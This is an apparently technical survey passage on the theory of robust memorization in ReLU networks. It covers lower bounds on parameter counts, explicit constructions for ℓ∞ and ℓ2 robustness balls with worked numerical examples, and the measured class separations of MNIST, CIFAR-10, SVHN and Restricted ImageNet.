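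VC dimension does grow with depth. Bartlett and colleagues also construct networks whose VC dimension is of order PL log(P/L), which nearly matches their upper bound. These networks need not be robust, however, because a large VC dimension is necessary for robust memorization but not sufficient. A refined upper bound replaces L with an average over the parameters, in which each first-layer parameter contributes L and each output-layer parameter contributes 1. A network with most of its parameters near the output therefore needs more parameters in total.

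Limited precision has a similar effect at any depth, because describing the network's weights and connections takes at least as many bits as there are shattered points. For the million images at ρ = 0.9994, a network with 32-bit weights needs at least roughly seven million parameters. The √(Nd) bound is therefore far too low for ordinary hardware.

### The combined lower bound

Kim and colleagues combine the VC bound with their bound on the width of the first layer. Suppose that every dataset of N points in d dimensions has a network with at most P parameters that robustly memorizes it at ratio ρ, in ℓ2. Then for every ρ between 0 and 1,

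P = Ω( (ρ² min{N, d} + 1)d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d} · √N ).

The first term comes from the first layer, which needs at least max{1, ρ² min{N − 1, d}} units with d weights each. The second term is the VC bound, which stays at √(Nd) for ratios above √(1 − 1/d). Each term is a lower bound by itself, and their sum is at most twice the larger one, so the larger term determines the growth rate. Kim and colleagues prove the theorem for two labels and show that it also holds for more.

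Which term is larger depends mainly on how N compares with powers of d. The boundaries in this table ignore constant factors.

| Number of training points | ρ near 0 | Intermediate ρ | ρ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N below d² | first layer | first layer | first layer |
| N between d² and d³ | VC | first layer | first layer |
| N between d³ and d⁴ | VC | first layer | VC |
| N above d⁴ | VC | VC | VC |

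In the middle two rows, the first-layer term becomes larger than the VC term when the ratio reaches about N^(1/4)/d. In the third row, the VC term becomes larger again when the ratio reaches about √(1 − N/d⁴).

For 50,000 images of 784 pixels each, d² is about 615,000 and d³ is about 480 million, so the first-layer term is larger than the VC term at every ratio. At ρ = 0.9, ignoring constant factors, the first-layer term is about 499,000 and the VC term is about 510. With the same number of points but only ten coordinates per point, the first-layer term falls to 91 while the VC term stays at about 510.

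This comparison depends on counting zeros as parameters. A wide first layer can be mostly zeros. For example, the layer of 196 units that each sum four pixels has only 784 nonzero weights. Kim and colleagues show that when only nonzero parameters count, the VC term still holds but the first-layer term no longer follows. For the 50,000 images at ρ = 0.9, the bound then drops from about half a million to about 500.

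If the spacing of the training points is unrestricted, Sontag's lower bound of (N − 1)/2 parameters also applies to robust architectures, and it exceeds √(Nd) once N is greater than about 4d. But the bound relies on datasets with extremely close points. Yang and Yang's bounds depend explicitly on the spacing, and they give a minimum of order N for width² × depth only when the logarithm of the inverse spacing is also of order N.

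The VC term holds without such extreme datasets. Kim and colleagues leave a distance of 2d² between neighbouring pairs, but 4√k is enough to keep ε at √k. The whole dataset then extends over only about 2N times ε. The VC term therefore still applies when the data are as evenly spaced as the Õ(√N) constructions require.

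## Building a network that works at every radius

Yu and colleagues gave an explicit method for building a network that robustly memorizes any dataset at any ℓ∞ radius below the maximum. It constructs the network directly from the data in polynomial time, without training, and the number of nonzero parameters is proportional to Nd. Deciding whether a very small fixed network can do the same job, however, is NP-hard. The lower bounds do not show that a network of moderate size is enough, and earlier existence proofs relied on universal approximation, which Yu and colleagues point out may need exponentially many parameters.

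### A score for each training point

Let p_i be the i-th training point, y_i its label and p_ij its j-th coordinate. Here λ is again the full ℓ∞ distance between classes, so λ = 2ε. An input x lies in the cube around p_i when every coordinate x_j is between p_ij − μ and p_ij + μ. Two ReLU units measure how far x_j is outside that interval:

σ(p_ij − x_j − μ) + σ(x_j − p_ij − μ).

Let S_i(x) be the sum of these excesses over all d coordinates. The score of x for the point p_i is

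E_i(x) = y_i − y_i · S_i(x) / (λ − 2μ).

- Inside the ball around p_i, every excess is zero and the score equals y_i.
- Outside that ball, at least one excess is positive, so the score is below y_i.
- Inside the ball of a point with a different label, the score is at most zero. The two centres differ by at least λ in some coordinate, and x is within μ of the other centre, so x differs from p_i by at least λ − μ in that coordinate. The excess there is at least λ − 2μ, which is enough to cancel y_i.

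The network outputs the largest of the N scores, or zero if they are all negative. If x is in the ball of a point with label y, that point's score is y, other points with the same label score at most y, and all the rest score at most zero. The output is therefore y.

The score is a sum of excesses, which is enough because it only has to be zero on one cube and at least λ − 2μ on the cubes with other labels. Using the ℓ∞ distance itself would require taking a maximum over d coordinates.

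### Two points in the plane

Take (0, 0) with label 1, (1, 0) with label 2, and μ = 0.4. Then λ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and λ − 2μ = 0.2, and the scores are

E₁ = 1 − 5 · [σ(−x₁ − 0.4) + σ(x₁ − 0.4) + σ(−x₂ − 0.4) + σ(x₂ − 0.4)]

E₂ = 2 − 10 · [σ(0.6 − x₁) + σ(x₁ − 1.4) + σ(−x₂ − 0.4) + σ(x₂ − 0.4)].

In the first square x₁ is at most 0.4, so σ(0.6 − x₁) is at least 0.2 and E₂ is at most 0, while E₁ is 1. In the second square x₁ is at least 0.6, so σ(x₁ − 0.4) is at least 0.2 and E₁ is at most 0, while E₂ is 2. The network therefore gives the correct label on both squares.

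| Input | Position | E₁ | E₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | first training point | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | corner of the first square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | midway between the points | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, −0.4) | corner of the second square | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | second training point | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | outside both squares | −2 | −10 | 0 |

Outside the squares, the output need not be a label. If we round it to the nearest label, as Yu and colleagues do, every input far from the data gets label 1. Label 2 extends only a little beyond its own square, to inputs whose total excess is below 0.05. So the boundary between the labels is at x₁ = 0.55 on the line through the two points, not at the midpoint.

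### Layer by layer

The network compares the input with one training point at a time, so its layers have to pass the whole input along until the last comparison. A ReLU would set negative coordinates to zero, so the first layer adds a constant A to every coordinate, with A larger than |p_ij| + μ for every i and j. For any x in one of the balls, each x_j + A is then positive, and later ReLUs leave it unchanged.

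The network also carries the largest score so far, m, which starts at zero. It updates m with the identity max(a, b) = a + σ(b − a). Each training point takes two hidden layers:

1. The first has 3d + 1 units. Of these, 2d units compute the excesses for p_i, d units carry the input and one holds m.
2. The second has d + 2 units. Again d units carry the input and one holds m, while the last computes σ(E_i − m).

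The next layer adds the last two values to get the new m. After the N-th point, the output layer does this addition and returns the result.

In the example, let A = 2 and take the input (0.4, 0.4). All four excesses for the first point are zero, so the second layer computes σ(1 − 0) = 1 and m becomes 1. The third layer receives the shifted input (2.4, 2.4) and compares it with the shifted second point (3, 2). One excess is 3 − 2.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the others are zero, so E₂ = 0. The fourth layer computes σ(0 − 1) = 0, and the output is 1 + 0 = 1.

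### Counting the parameters

The network has width 3d + 1 and depth 2N + 1. Yu and colleagues give the number of nonzero parameters as

(N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2.

The published count omits the two layers for the first point, but it also allows 8d parameters for each later point's excesses, when 2d weights and 2d biases are enough. Counting directly gives (N − 1)(8d + 5) + 9d + 3 nonzero parameters. The published total is too low for two or three points and higher than necessary for four or more. In the two-point example, it is 31, but the network has 42 nonzero parameters. Both formulas grow like Nd, and neither depends on the radius or the number of labels.

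The parameter count rises to O(Nd²) when it includes zeros, as Kim and colleagues note. A unit that carries one coordinate needs only one nonzero weight, but its row in the weight matrix has an entry for every unit in the previous layer. The matrices between layers of 3d + 1 and d + 2 units have about 3d² entries each, and there are two per training point, so the full count is about 6Nd². The two-point network has 125 parameters by this count. For 50,000 images of 784 pixels, the network has about 314 million nonzero parameters, or about 185 billion including zeros. Software that stores only the nonzero weights would avoid nearly all of this overhead.

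### Exchanging width for depth

The scores do not depend on each other, so the network could also compute them all at once. A first layer of 2Nd units would compute every excess, and a second layer of N units would compute every score. Pairwise comparisons would then select the largest score, halving the number of candidates at each layer. For the 50,000 images, this reduces the depth from 100,001 to 19. The number of nonzero parameters also falls slightly, to about 6Nd. But the first layer has 78 million units, and the full matrices have about four trillion entries. When N is much larger than d, the deep version takes far less storage if zero entries are stored too.

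Egosi and colleagues instead made the network narrower. Their network processes one training point at a time, and one coordinate at a time within each point. For ℓ∞ balls, it computes |x_j − p_ij| for each coordinate in turn and keeps the largest, which is the exact ℓ∞ distance. A ramp then lowers the score from y_i to zero as that distance grows from μ to λ − μ. The network needs d units to carry the input, three for the current coordinate and one for the largest score so far, so its width is d + 4. Its depth is O(Nd).

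This is close to the d units that some datasets require in ℓ∞ when ρ is above 1/2. Egosi and colleagues also show that width d + 1 is enough at any radius below the maximum, but their bound on the depth at that width grows exponentially with d.

Reducing the width by a factor of about three makes the network larger overall, because every layer still carries d coordinates and there are now about Nd layers instead of 2N. The number of nonzero parameters becomes proportional to Nd², and the total number, including zeros, becomes proportional to Nd³. Both counts increase by a factor of roughly d.

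### What happens to the weights near the maximum radius

In the network of Yu and colleagues, the radius affects only the values of the parameters, not their number, so the parameter count does not reflect how large the weights become. The score multiplies the total excess by y_i/(λ − 2μ), which equals y_i/(λ(1 − ρ)). With λ = 1 and a label of 10, this weight is 50 at ρ = 0.8, 1,000 at ρ = 0.99 and 100,000 at ρ = 0.9999.

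Some of this steepness is unavoidable if the output must equal the label exactly, but the individual weights can stay small. Ten successive units with weight 2 multiply a positive number by 1,024, so a network can replace one large weight with a number of layers proportional to that weight's logarithm. Each added layer must also pass the input forward, which requires another d nonzero parameters.

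With small weights, the network would still be sensitive to rounding errors, because the same steep slope multiplies them. In 32-bit arithmetic, a shifted pixel value near 2 can be off by about 10⁻⁷. At a corner of a cube, all 784 coordinates are exactly on the boundary, so in the worst case their errors add up to a false excess of about 0.00008. With λ = 1 and a label of 10, this lowers the score by about 0.08 at ρ = 0.99, and rounding to the nearest label would correct it. At ρ = 0.999, it lowers the score by about 0.8, and the network can return the wrong label.

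The slope is steep because the network must output the labels exactly. A gentler slope can work when only the sign of the output matters. Yu and colleagues use this in a second construction, for two labels, whose weights stay bounded as the radius approaches its limit.

### The earlier construction and its limit

Li and colleagues had already built robust networks of nearly the same size, but only for two labels and for radii below half the maximum. For data in a ball of radius 1, their network has

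O(Nd log(d/μ) + N · polylog(N/μ))

nonzero parameters, where polylog means a power of the logarithm. The construction of Yu and colleagues removes the logarithms, the restriction to two labels and the limit on the radius.

The older network adds scores instead of taking their maximum. For each training point with label +1, it computes a bump, a function that is above 3/4 on the point's ball and below 1/(2N) on every ball with label −1. It multiplies the sum of the bumps by 4 and subtracts 5/2. On a ball with label +1, the result is above 4 × 3/4 − 5/2 = 1/2. On a ball with label −1, the bumps, of which there are at most N, add up to less than 1/2, so the result is below 4 × 1/2 − 5/2 = −1/2, and the sign matches the label in both cases.

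Because many small values could add up to a large one, each bump has to fall below 1/(2N). A maximum does not have this problem, so a score of zero is low enough for any N. To make the bumps fall so far, Li and colleagues use a function of the form 1/(1 + cDᵐ), where D is the squared distance to the training point, c is a constant and m is a whole number. The nearest ball with the other label begins at distance 2ε − μ. Ignoring approximation errors, the bump falls far enough if

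((2 − ρ)/ρ)²ᵐ ≥ 16N.

For N = 50,000, this requires m = 7 at ρ = 0.5, m = 34 at ρ = 0.9 and m = 340 at ρ = 0.99. The method would therefore still work beyond half the maximum radius, but m would grow like log(N)/(1 − ρ) and the stated parameter count would no longer hold.

The network is Õ(Nd) units wide because the bumps are side by side. Li and colleagues suggested that, if their upper bound is tight, this width could explain why wider networks are easier to train robustly. The later constructions weaken that explanation because a width of about d is enough for any number of points, although training may not find such narrow networks.

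### Round balls require approximate squares

A cube has flat faces, and a ReLU unit is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other, so 2d units can represent a cube exactly. ReLU units can also compute the ℓ1 distance exactly, because it is a sum of terms of the form |t| = σ(t) + σ(−t). But the surface of an ℓ2 ball is curved, and a ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it cannot compute the squared ℓ2 distance exactly on any region.

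When ρ is below 1/√d, one can enclose each round ball in a cube and use the ℓ∞ network, as the cubes are certain to be disjoint. At larger ratios, the cubes may overlap because ℓ∞ distances can be smaller than ℓ2 distances by a factor of √d. The network then has to follow the round shape more closely.

It does not have to follow it perfectly, because there is a gap between balls with different labels in which any output is allowed. Let w = 2ε − 2μ be the width of that gap. Egosi and colleagues use it as follows for each training point:

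1. Divide each coordinate difference |x_j − p_ij| by 2ε, and approximate the square of the result with an error of at most (1 − ρ)²/(4d).
2. Add the d approximate squares and multiply by 4ε². The estimated squared distance is then off by at most w²/4.
3. On the point's own ball, the estimate is at most μ² + w²/4. On a ball with another label the distance is at least μ + w, so the estimate is at least μ² + 3w²/4.
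4. Lower the score linearly from y_i to zero between those two values, and update the largest score so far.

The approximation in the first step is reliable only for numbers between 0 and 1. If a coordinate differs by more than 2ε, the network adds a penalty that reduces the score to zero.

The standard way to square a number t between 0 and 1 uses the function g that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying g repeatedly gives zigzags with more and more teeth, and

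t² ≈ t − g(t)/4 − g(g(t))/16 − g(g(g(t)))/64 − …

Each additional term divides the maximum error by four, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. With 784 pixels and ρ = 0.9, the allowed error is about 0.000003, which takes nine terms to reach, while ρ = 0.99 requires twelve terms.

The network has width d + 6 and depth O(Nd log(d/(1 − ρ))), or about Nd log d at a fixed ratio. Unlike the ℓ∞ network, it becomes deeper as the balls approach each other. Its weights also grow, because the ramp in the fourth step has slope 2y_i/w², which is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)². This rate comes from a loose estimate in the third step. The exact difference between the squared distances is (2ε − μ)² − μ² = 4ε²(1 − ρ), so a ramp fitted to it would need a slope proportional only to 1/(1 − ρ).

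The same method covers other ℓp balls, with separation and radius both measured in ℓp. For whole numbers p of 2 or more, the network computes p-th powers by repeated multiplication, and width d + 9 is enough. For other values of p above 1, Egosi and colleagues approximate the power with a polynomial and use width d + 12. The depth then grows in proportion to d^(1 + 1/p)/(1 − ρ), up to logarithmic factors, so radii near the maximum require much deeper networks.

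Yu and colleagues also have an ℓp version for whole numbers p. It handles the coordinates in parallel, so its depth is proportional to N instead of Nd, but the depth also contains the logarithm of the data's extent. Egosi and colleagues avoid this logarithm by dividing by the separation before squaring, so distant training points don't require a larger network than near ones.

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and treats ρ as fixed. The second-to-last column counts only the nonzero parameters of each design, and the last column counts all parameters, including zeros.

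| Construction | Balls | Ratios | Width | Depth | Nonzero | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | below 1/2 | Nd | logarithmic | Nd | N²d² |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ∞ | below 1 | d | N | Nd | Nd² |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ2 | below 1 | d | N | Nd | Nd² |
| Egosi and colleagues | ℓ∞ | below 1 | d | Nd | Nd² | Nd³ |
| Egosi and colleagues | ℓ2 | below 1 | d | Nd | Nd² | Nd³ |

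## Fewer parameters than data points when the radius is small

The robust networks of Yu and colleagues and of Egosi and colleagues have at least on the order of N parameters. Ordinary memorization needs only about √N, because a single weight can store many points. The same method works for robust memorization if the robustness balls are small enough.

### Many labels in one weight

Vardi and colleagues memorize N points in three steps.

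1. A single unit projects the points onto a line and stretches the line until any two of them are at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives each point its own whole number, its position.
2. The network divides the points into groups, in order along the line. For each group it stores two long binary numbers as weights: u, which strings together the positions of the group's points, and w, which strings together their labels in the same order. For a given input, the network selects the u and w of the group whose part of the line contains it.
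3. Later layers read the positions out of u one after another. When a position matches the input, the network outputs the corresponding label from w.

Suppose a group has three points at positions 2, 5 and 9, with labels 2, 2 and 1. The positions in four-digit binary are 0010, 0101 and 1001, so u is 001001011001, which is 601. If the digit 0 stands for label 1 and the digit 1 for label 2, then w is 110, which is 6. The two weights 601 and 6 store the positions and labels of all three points. For an input at position 9, the network reads 2, 5 and 9 from u, finds that the third one matches, and takes the third digit of w, which is 0, so the label is 1.

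The network reads digits using the function g from the approximation of squares, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the unit interval. Applying g i times gives a zigzag that rises where the i-th binary digit of its argument is 0 and falls where that digit is 1. The network detects the direction by evaluating the zigzag at two nearby points. For a number w with n binary digits, these points are w/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺² and w/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For example, they are 25/32 and 26/32 when w = 6 and n = 3.

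| Times g is applied | Value from 25/32 | Value from 26/32 | Direction | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14/32 | 12/32 | falls | 1 |
| 2 | 28/32 | 24/32 | falls | 1 |
| 3 | 8/32 | 16/32 | rises | 0 |

The digits are 110, which is correct. The size of each change is known in advance (2/32, then 4/32, then 8/32), so the network multiplies the drop by 16, 8 or 4 and applies a ReLU to get exactly 1 or 0.

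The network must then keep the matching label and discard the others, which it can do without multiplying two computed values. Let t be 1 if a position matches the input and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the corresponding label, written in c binary digits. Then σ(v + 2ᶜ⁺¹(t − 1)) equals v when t = 1 and 0 when t = 0. At most one position matches, so summing these values over the group gives the right label.

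### How many layers and how many digits

No layer has more than 12 units, so apart from the d weights of the first unit, the parameter count is proportional to the depth. Selecting the group takes a few layers per group, and reading u takes a few layers per digit. With about √N groups of about √N points each, both steps take √N layers, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants are large. In Kim and colleagues' version of this network, selection takes three layers per group, and reading takes 3b + 2 layers per point, where b is the number of digits in each position. For a million images of 784 pixels whose norms are at most 100 times the smallest distance between two images, each position has 56 digits. The best division is into about 7,500 groups of 133 points, which gives about 45,000 layers. Each layer of 12 units has up to 156 parameters, so the total is several million, while a shallow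 network that fits a piecewise linear function has only about three million. With these constants, packing points into weights starts to save parameters only at several million points.

The weights are also very long, with about 7,400 binary digits in each u in this example. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for any exponent a between 0 and 1/2, memorizing N points with about N^(1−a) parameters requires about Nᵃ bits per weight, up to logarithmic factors, and that this many bits are enough. Using more than about √N bits per weight does not reduce the number of parameters further, because the lower bound of about √N parameters holds even with unlimited precision.

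Such a network is very sensitive to rounding. Each application of g doubles small differences, so an error in the last digit of u grows to full size by the time the network reads that digit. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, too few for even one of the 56-digit positions. One wrong digit in w changes a training label, and one wrong digit in u can leave a training point with no matching position.

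### Exchanging depth for width

A network with tens of thousands of layers is impractical, and a wider one can be shallower. Vardi and colleagues already showed that Õ(N/L) parameters are enough at any depth L up to √N. Yang and Yang give a more precise trade-off for N points in a ball of radius 1, where δ is the smallest distance between any two points, whether or not their labels differ. For a fixed input dimension, their networks have a width W and a depth L with

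W²L² log W = O(N(log(1/δ) + log C)).

With few labels, and ignoring log W, W²L² is of order N log(1/δ).

Their network reads several points of a group at once. Reading γ points takes about as many layers as reading one, but each layer needs about 2^γ units because the network must skip the digits of earlier points several at a time. A single layer can do the work of k successive applications of g if it has about 2ᵏ units, which is enough to produce the whole zigzag at once. Doubling the width therefore slightly more than halves the depth, so the parameter count, which is of order W²L, nearly doubles.

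Yang and Yang also prove lower bounds. Any architecture that memorizes all such datasets must have W²L² of order at least N log C/(log N + log C) and at least min{N, log²(1/δ)}. If log(1/δ) and log C both grow like log N, their construction reaches W²L² of order N for suitable widths, which is the best possible rate for any architecture. With only two labels, a logarithmic gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

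### From points to balls

The projection onto a line is the main obstacle to robustness. A single line has to separate about N²/2 pairs of points, and the guarantee is only that each pair's distance shrinks by a factor of at most roughly N²√d. A ball, however, keeps its full radius on the line. The projected balls are therefore guaranteed to stay apart only for ratios of order 1/(N²√d), which is about 10⁻¹¹ for 50,000 images of 784 pixels.

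Kim and colleagues project onto m = O(log N) dimensions instead, where all distances between points shrink by nearly the same factor. They then use a grid to turn each ball into a whole number:

1. The first layer projects the data and multiplies the result by about 1.2√d/ε. Points with different labels are then at least √m apart, and every ball has a radius of at most about 1.2ρ√d.
2. A grid divides the m-dimensional space into cubes with sides of length 1. The diagonal of such a cube is √m, so no cube contains two training points with different labels.
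3. The second layer shifts the data so that no ball touches a grid line.
4. The next layers round every coordinate down and combine the results into a cell number. If R is larger than every coordinate, the cell (a, b) in the plane gets the number aR + b. With R = 10, the cell (3, 7) gets 37.
5. The remaining layers memorize the label for each cell number by the digit method.

The first four steps map every input in a ball to the same whole number, so the last step is ordinary memorization. Only balls with the same label can share a cell, and there are at most N cell numbers to memorize.

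The limit on ρ comes from the third step. Each coordinate can have its own shift, and only the fractional parts of the N values matter. These fractional parts divide a circle of length 1 into N gaps, so at least one gap has length 1/N or more. A grid line in the middle of that gap is at least 1/(2N) from every point. For four points with fractional parts 0.1, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.9, the widest gap runs from 0.5 to 0.9. A line at 0.7 is at least 0.2 from all of them, more than the guaranteed 1/8.

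Kim and colleagues round the shift to a short binary number, which leaves every point at least 1/(3N) from the nearest grid line. If ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), each projected ball has radius at most 1.2/(5N) = 0.24/N, which is less than 1/(3N), so every ball fits inside its cell. The √d in the limit on ρ comes from the projection, and the N comes from the gaps. One shift cannot handle much larger balls for every dataset, because if the fractional parts are evenly spaced, every possible grid line is within 1/(2N) of some point.

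The small space between the balls and the grid lines is also necessary. Rounding down jumps at every whole number, and a ReLU network has to replace each jump with a steep ramp. It therefore gives wrong values in a thin band just above each whole number. The balls stay at least 1/(3N) − 1/(4N) = 1/(12N) away from the grid lines, so bands of that width do no harm. (The published proof uses bands of width 1/(4N), which can overlap a ball. Narrower bands need steeper ramps but no additional parameters.)

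### What the small-radius network costs

The projection has md parameters, the shift and the grid have about m² each, up to logarithmic factors, and the digit method has Õ(√N). Since m is logarithmic in N, the total is Õ(√N + d). Ordinary memorization requires at least about √N + d parameters, so for ρ up to 1/(5N√d), robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, up to logarithmic factors. The number of bits per weight is also Õ(√N).

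However, the logarithmic factors are large. The proof sets m to about 864 ln N, which is about 9,300 for 50,000 points. Images of 784 pixels have fewer coordinates than that, so the proof omits the projection and uses a grid in all 784 dimensions.

The digit method makes the network extremely deep, but this depth isn't necessary. The last step is ordinary memorization of whole numbers, so it could instead use the wider and shallower networks of Yang and Yang, which would require more parameters.

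The range of ratios is tiny. For 50,000 images of 784 pixels, the upper limit, 1/(5N√d), is one seven-millionth. In ℓ∞, the usual factor of √d lowers the limit to 1/(5Nd), about one 200-millionth.

### Larger balls, one group at a time

For ratios between 1/(5N√d) and 1/(5√d), a single grid may not avoid all N balls, but it can avoid the balls of a smaller group. Kim and colleagues divide the training set into groups of about

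n = 1/(5ρ√d)

points, with a separately shifted grid for each group. By the same argument about gaps, some shift keeps the n balls of the group inside their cells. The balls of all other groups may cross grid lines.

For each group, a subnetwork memorizes the labels of the cells that contain the group's balls and outputs 0 for every other cell number. The subnetworks run in sequence, and the network keeps the largest output so far. For an input in the ball of a point with label y, the subnetwork for that point's group outputs y. Every other subnetwork should output either 0 or y, so that the largest output is y.

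This works because a ball with a different label cannot reach into one of the group's cells. The group's point is at least 1/(3n) from every side of its cell, so the whole cell lies within √m(1 − 1/(3n)) of it. Each ball has a radius of at most 1/(4n), so if a ball with a different label reached the cell, its centre would be less than √m from the group's point. This is impossible because points with different labels are at least √m apart.

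Each subnetwork needs Õ(√n) parameters, and there are about N/n of them. Their total is

(N/n) · √n = N/√n, which is of order N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2).

Over this range, the parameter count rises from √N, when all N points form one group, to N, when every point is its own group. The table shows the values in between for 50,000 images of 784 pixels. Its last column leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the parameters of the first layer.

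| ρ | Points per group | Groups | N/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7,000,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 224 |
| 0.000001 | about 7,100 | about 7 | 590 |
| 0.00001 | about 710 | about 70 | 1,900 |
| 0.0001 | about 71 | about 700 | 5,900 |
| 0.001 | about 7 | about 7,100 | 19,000 |
| 1/140 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Each weight needs fewer bits as the groups become smaller, because it has to store fewer points. The requirement is Õ(√n) bits per weight, so the number of parameters times the bits per parameter stays near N throughout the range. Kim and colleagues point out that, up to logarithmic factors, networks with these parameter counts cannot work with fewer bits.

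### The part of each ball that stays wrong

The group method does not achieve robust memorization in the strict sense, because a ball that crosses another group's grid line also crosses the band where the network rounds incorrectly.

Suppose a ball lies across the border between the cells (3, 7) and (4, 7), with R = 10. The computed cell number is 37 on one side and 47 on the other. Because the number changes continuously, it takes every value in between, including 42. If the cell (4, 2) contains a ball of the current group with a different label, the subnetwork outputs that label on a thin slice of the first ball. The network keeps the largest output, so its final output on that slice is wrong whenever the wrong label is larger than the right one.

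Kim and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee. For any η > 0, the network gives a wrong output with probability at most η on an input drawn uniformly at random from any single ball. A band of thickness t covers at most a fraction of about 0.4√d · t/μ of a ball of radius μ, so thinner bands make the error as small as desired. Thinner bands require larger weights, with about log(1/η) additional bits, but no additional parameters.

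However small η is, the slice still exists, and an attacker who knows the weights can work out where it lies. Random testing would probably miss it. With η = 10⁻⁹, for example, a million random inputs from one ball have at most a 0.1% chance of revealing an error. The slice can also be much closer to the training point than the radius μ. The definition even allows an error at the training point itself, since a single point has no volume. Errors at the training points are easy to remove by shifting the grid lines slightly off all N points and making the bands thin enough to miss them, but the slices elsewhere in the balls remain.

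If the network must be correct at every point of every ball, the smallest parameter count proved sufficient for these ratios is Õ(N + d). Kim and colleagues derive it from a narrower network by Egosi and colleagues, which first projects the data onto O(log N) dimensions and then compares the result with one training point at a time. At ρ = 0.00001 in the table, full robustness raises the proved count from about 1,900 to about 50,000, again ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the first layer. No lower bound shows that this increase is necessary.

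Threshold units would remove the error. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its input is above a fixed value and 0 otherwise. Because its output can jump, a network that combines threshold units with ReLUs can round down exactly. Kim and colleagues note that such a network robustly memorizes the data without exceptions, with the same Õ(N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2)) parameters. But a threshold unit's output is flat on both sides of the jump, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot use its gradient to adjust the weights before it.

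## Working out the size needed for a given dataset

The bounds depend on N, d, the norm and the robustness ratio ρ. N and d are easy to count. Most of the work is in computing ρ, which depends on the distance between the closest two training points with different labels.

### From a dataset to a ratio

1. Choose the norm and the radius μ to match the changes the network has to withstand. ℓ∞ suits a small change to every pixel, and ℓ2 suits a limit on the total change.
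2. Count N and d in the form in which the network receives the data.
3. For every training point, find the nearest point with a different label.
4. Inspect the closest pairs. Remove identical inputs that have different labels, and correct or remove mislabelled points.
5. Halve the smallest remaining distance to get ε, and divide μ by ε to get ρ. If ρ is 1 or more, no ReLU network can robustly memorize the data at that radius.
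6. Find the range that contains ρ and read off the bounds.

A graphics processor can do the third step in minutes for a dataset of 50,000 images in ten equal classes. Such a dataset has 1.125 billion pairs of images with different labels, and comparing them all takes about 3.5 trillion subtractions at 3,072 coordinates per image. The search should be exact, because an approximate one can miss the closest pair and overestimate ε.

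Data augmentation affects the second step, since every altered copy is another training point. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and shifts each image at random by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically. Whole-pixel shifts give 25 versions of each image, so N becomes 1.25 million if the network must be robust at all of them. The search for the closest pair must then include the shifted images.

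The fourth step matters because ε is a minimum, so one bad pair can determine it for the whole dataset. If an image appears twice with different labels, ε is zero and no network can fit both copies, even without robustness. Removing points means the bounds no longer guarantee anything around them.

### Measured separations of four image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) carried out this search in ℓ∞ for four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The paper gives full distances between classes, so the table halves them to get ε.

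| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ attack radius μ | Closest pair with different labels | ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.056 |

All four ratios are below 1, so robust memorization is possible at these radii. But many MNIST experiments use a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.1, which raises ρ to 0.81.

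Two of the datasets needed cleaning first. SVHN's 73,257 training images include one that appears twice with different labels and one that is very noisy. Yang and colleagues removed these three examples to get the distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. They also describe a systematic version of this cleaning, called adversarial pruning, which removes training examples until the classes are a chosen distance apart.

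Adding data never increases ε, so for a fixed radius, ρ never falls as a dataset grows. Adding the test images to the training set would reduce ε for these four datasets only if two test images with different labels were closer together than any two training images with different labels. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label is 0.812 for MNIST, 0.220 for CIFAR-10, 0.110 for SVHN and 0.224 for Restricted ImageNet, and each is larger than the smallest such distance within the training set.

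These measurements give only a weak lower bound on distances in ℓ2. An ℓ2 distance is at least as large as the ℓ∞ distance, so the closest CIFAR-10 pair is at least 0.212 apart in ℓ2. A common ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which would be far too large if the separation were only half that distance, 0.106. Estimating the ℓ2 separation requires a separate search for the closest pair in ℓ2.

### The bounds by range of ρ

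The table gives the bounds on the full parameter count in ℓ2 when N is at least d, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The sufficient counts are from Kim and colleagues, with a term d added where the first layer could dominate the count.

| ρ | Necessary | Sufficient | Width of the sufficient network |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N + d | √N + d | log N |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | √N + d | N + d | log N |
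| above 1/(5√d) | ρ²d² + d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d} · √N | Nd²ρ⁴ + d | ρ²d |

In the middle row, N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) + d parameters are enough if the network may be wrong on a tiny fraction of each ball. The logarithmic width in that row cannot be much smaller, because Egosi and colleagues proved that the width must grow like log N to keep the radius from shrinking as N grows.

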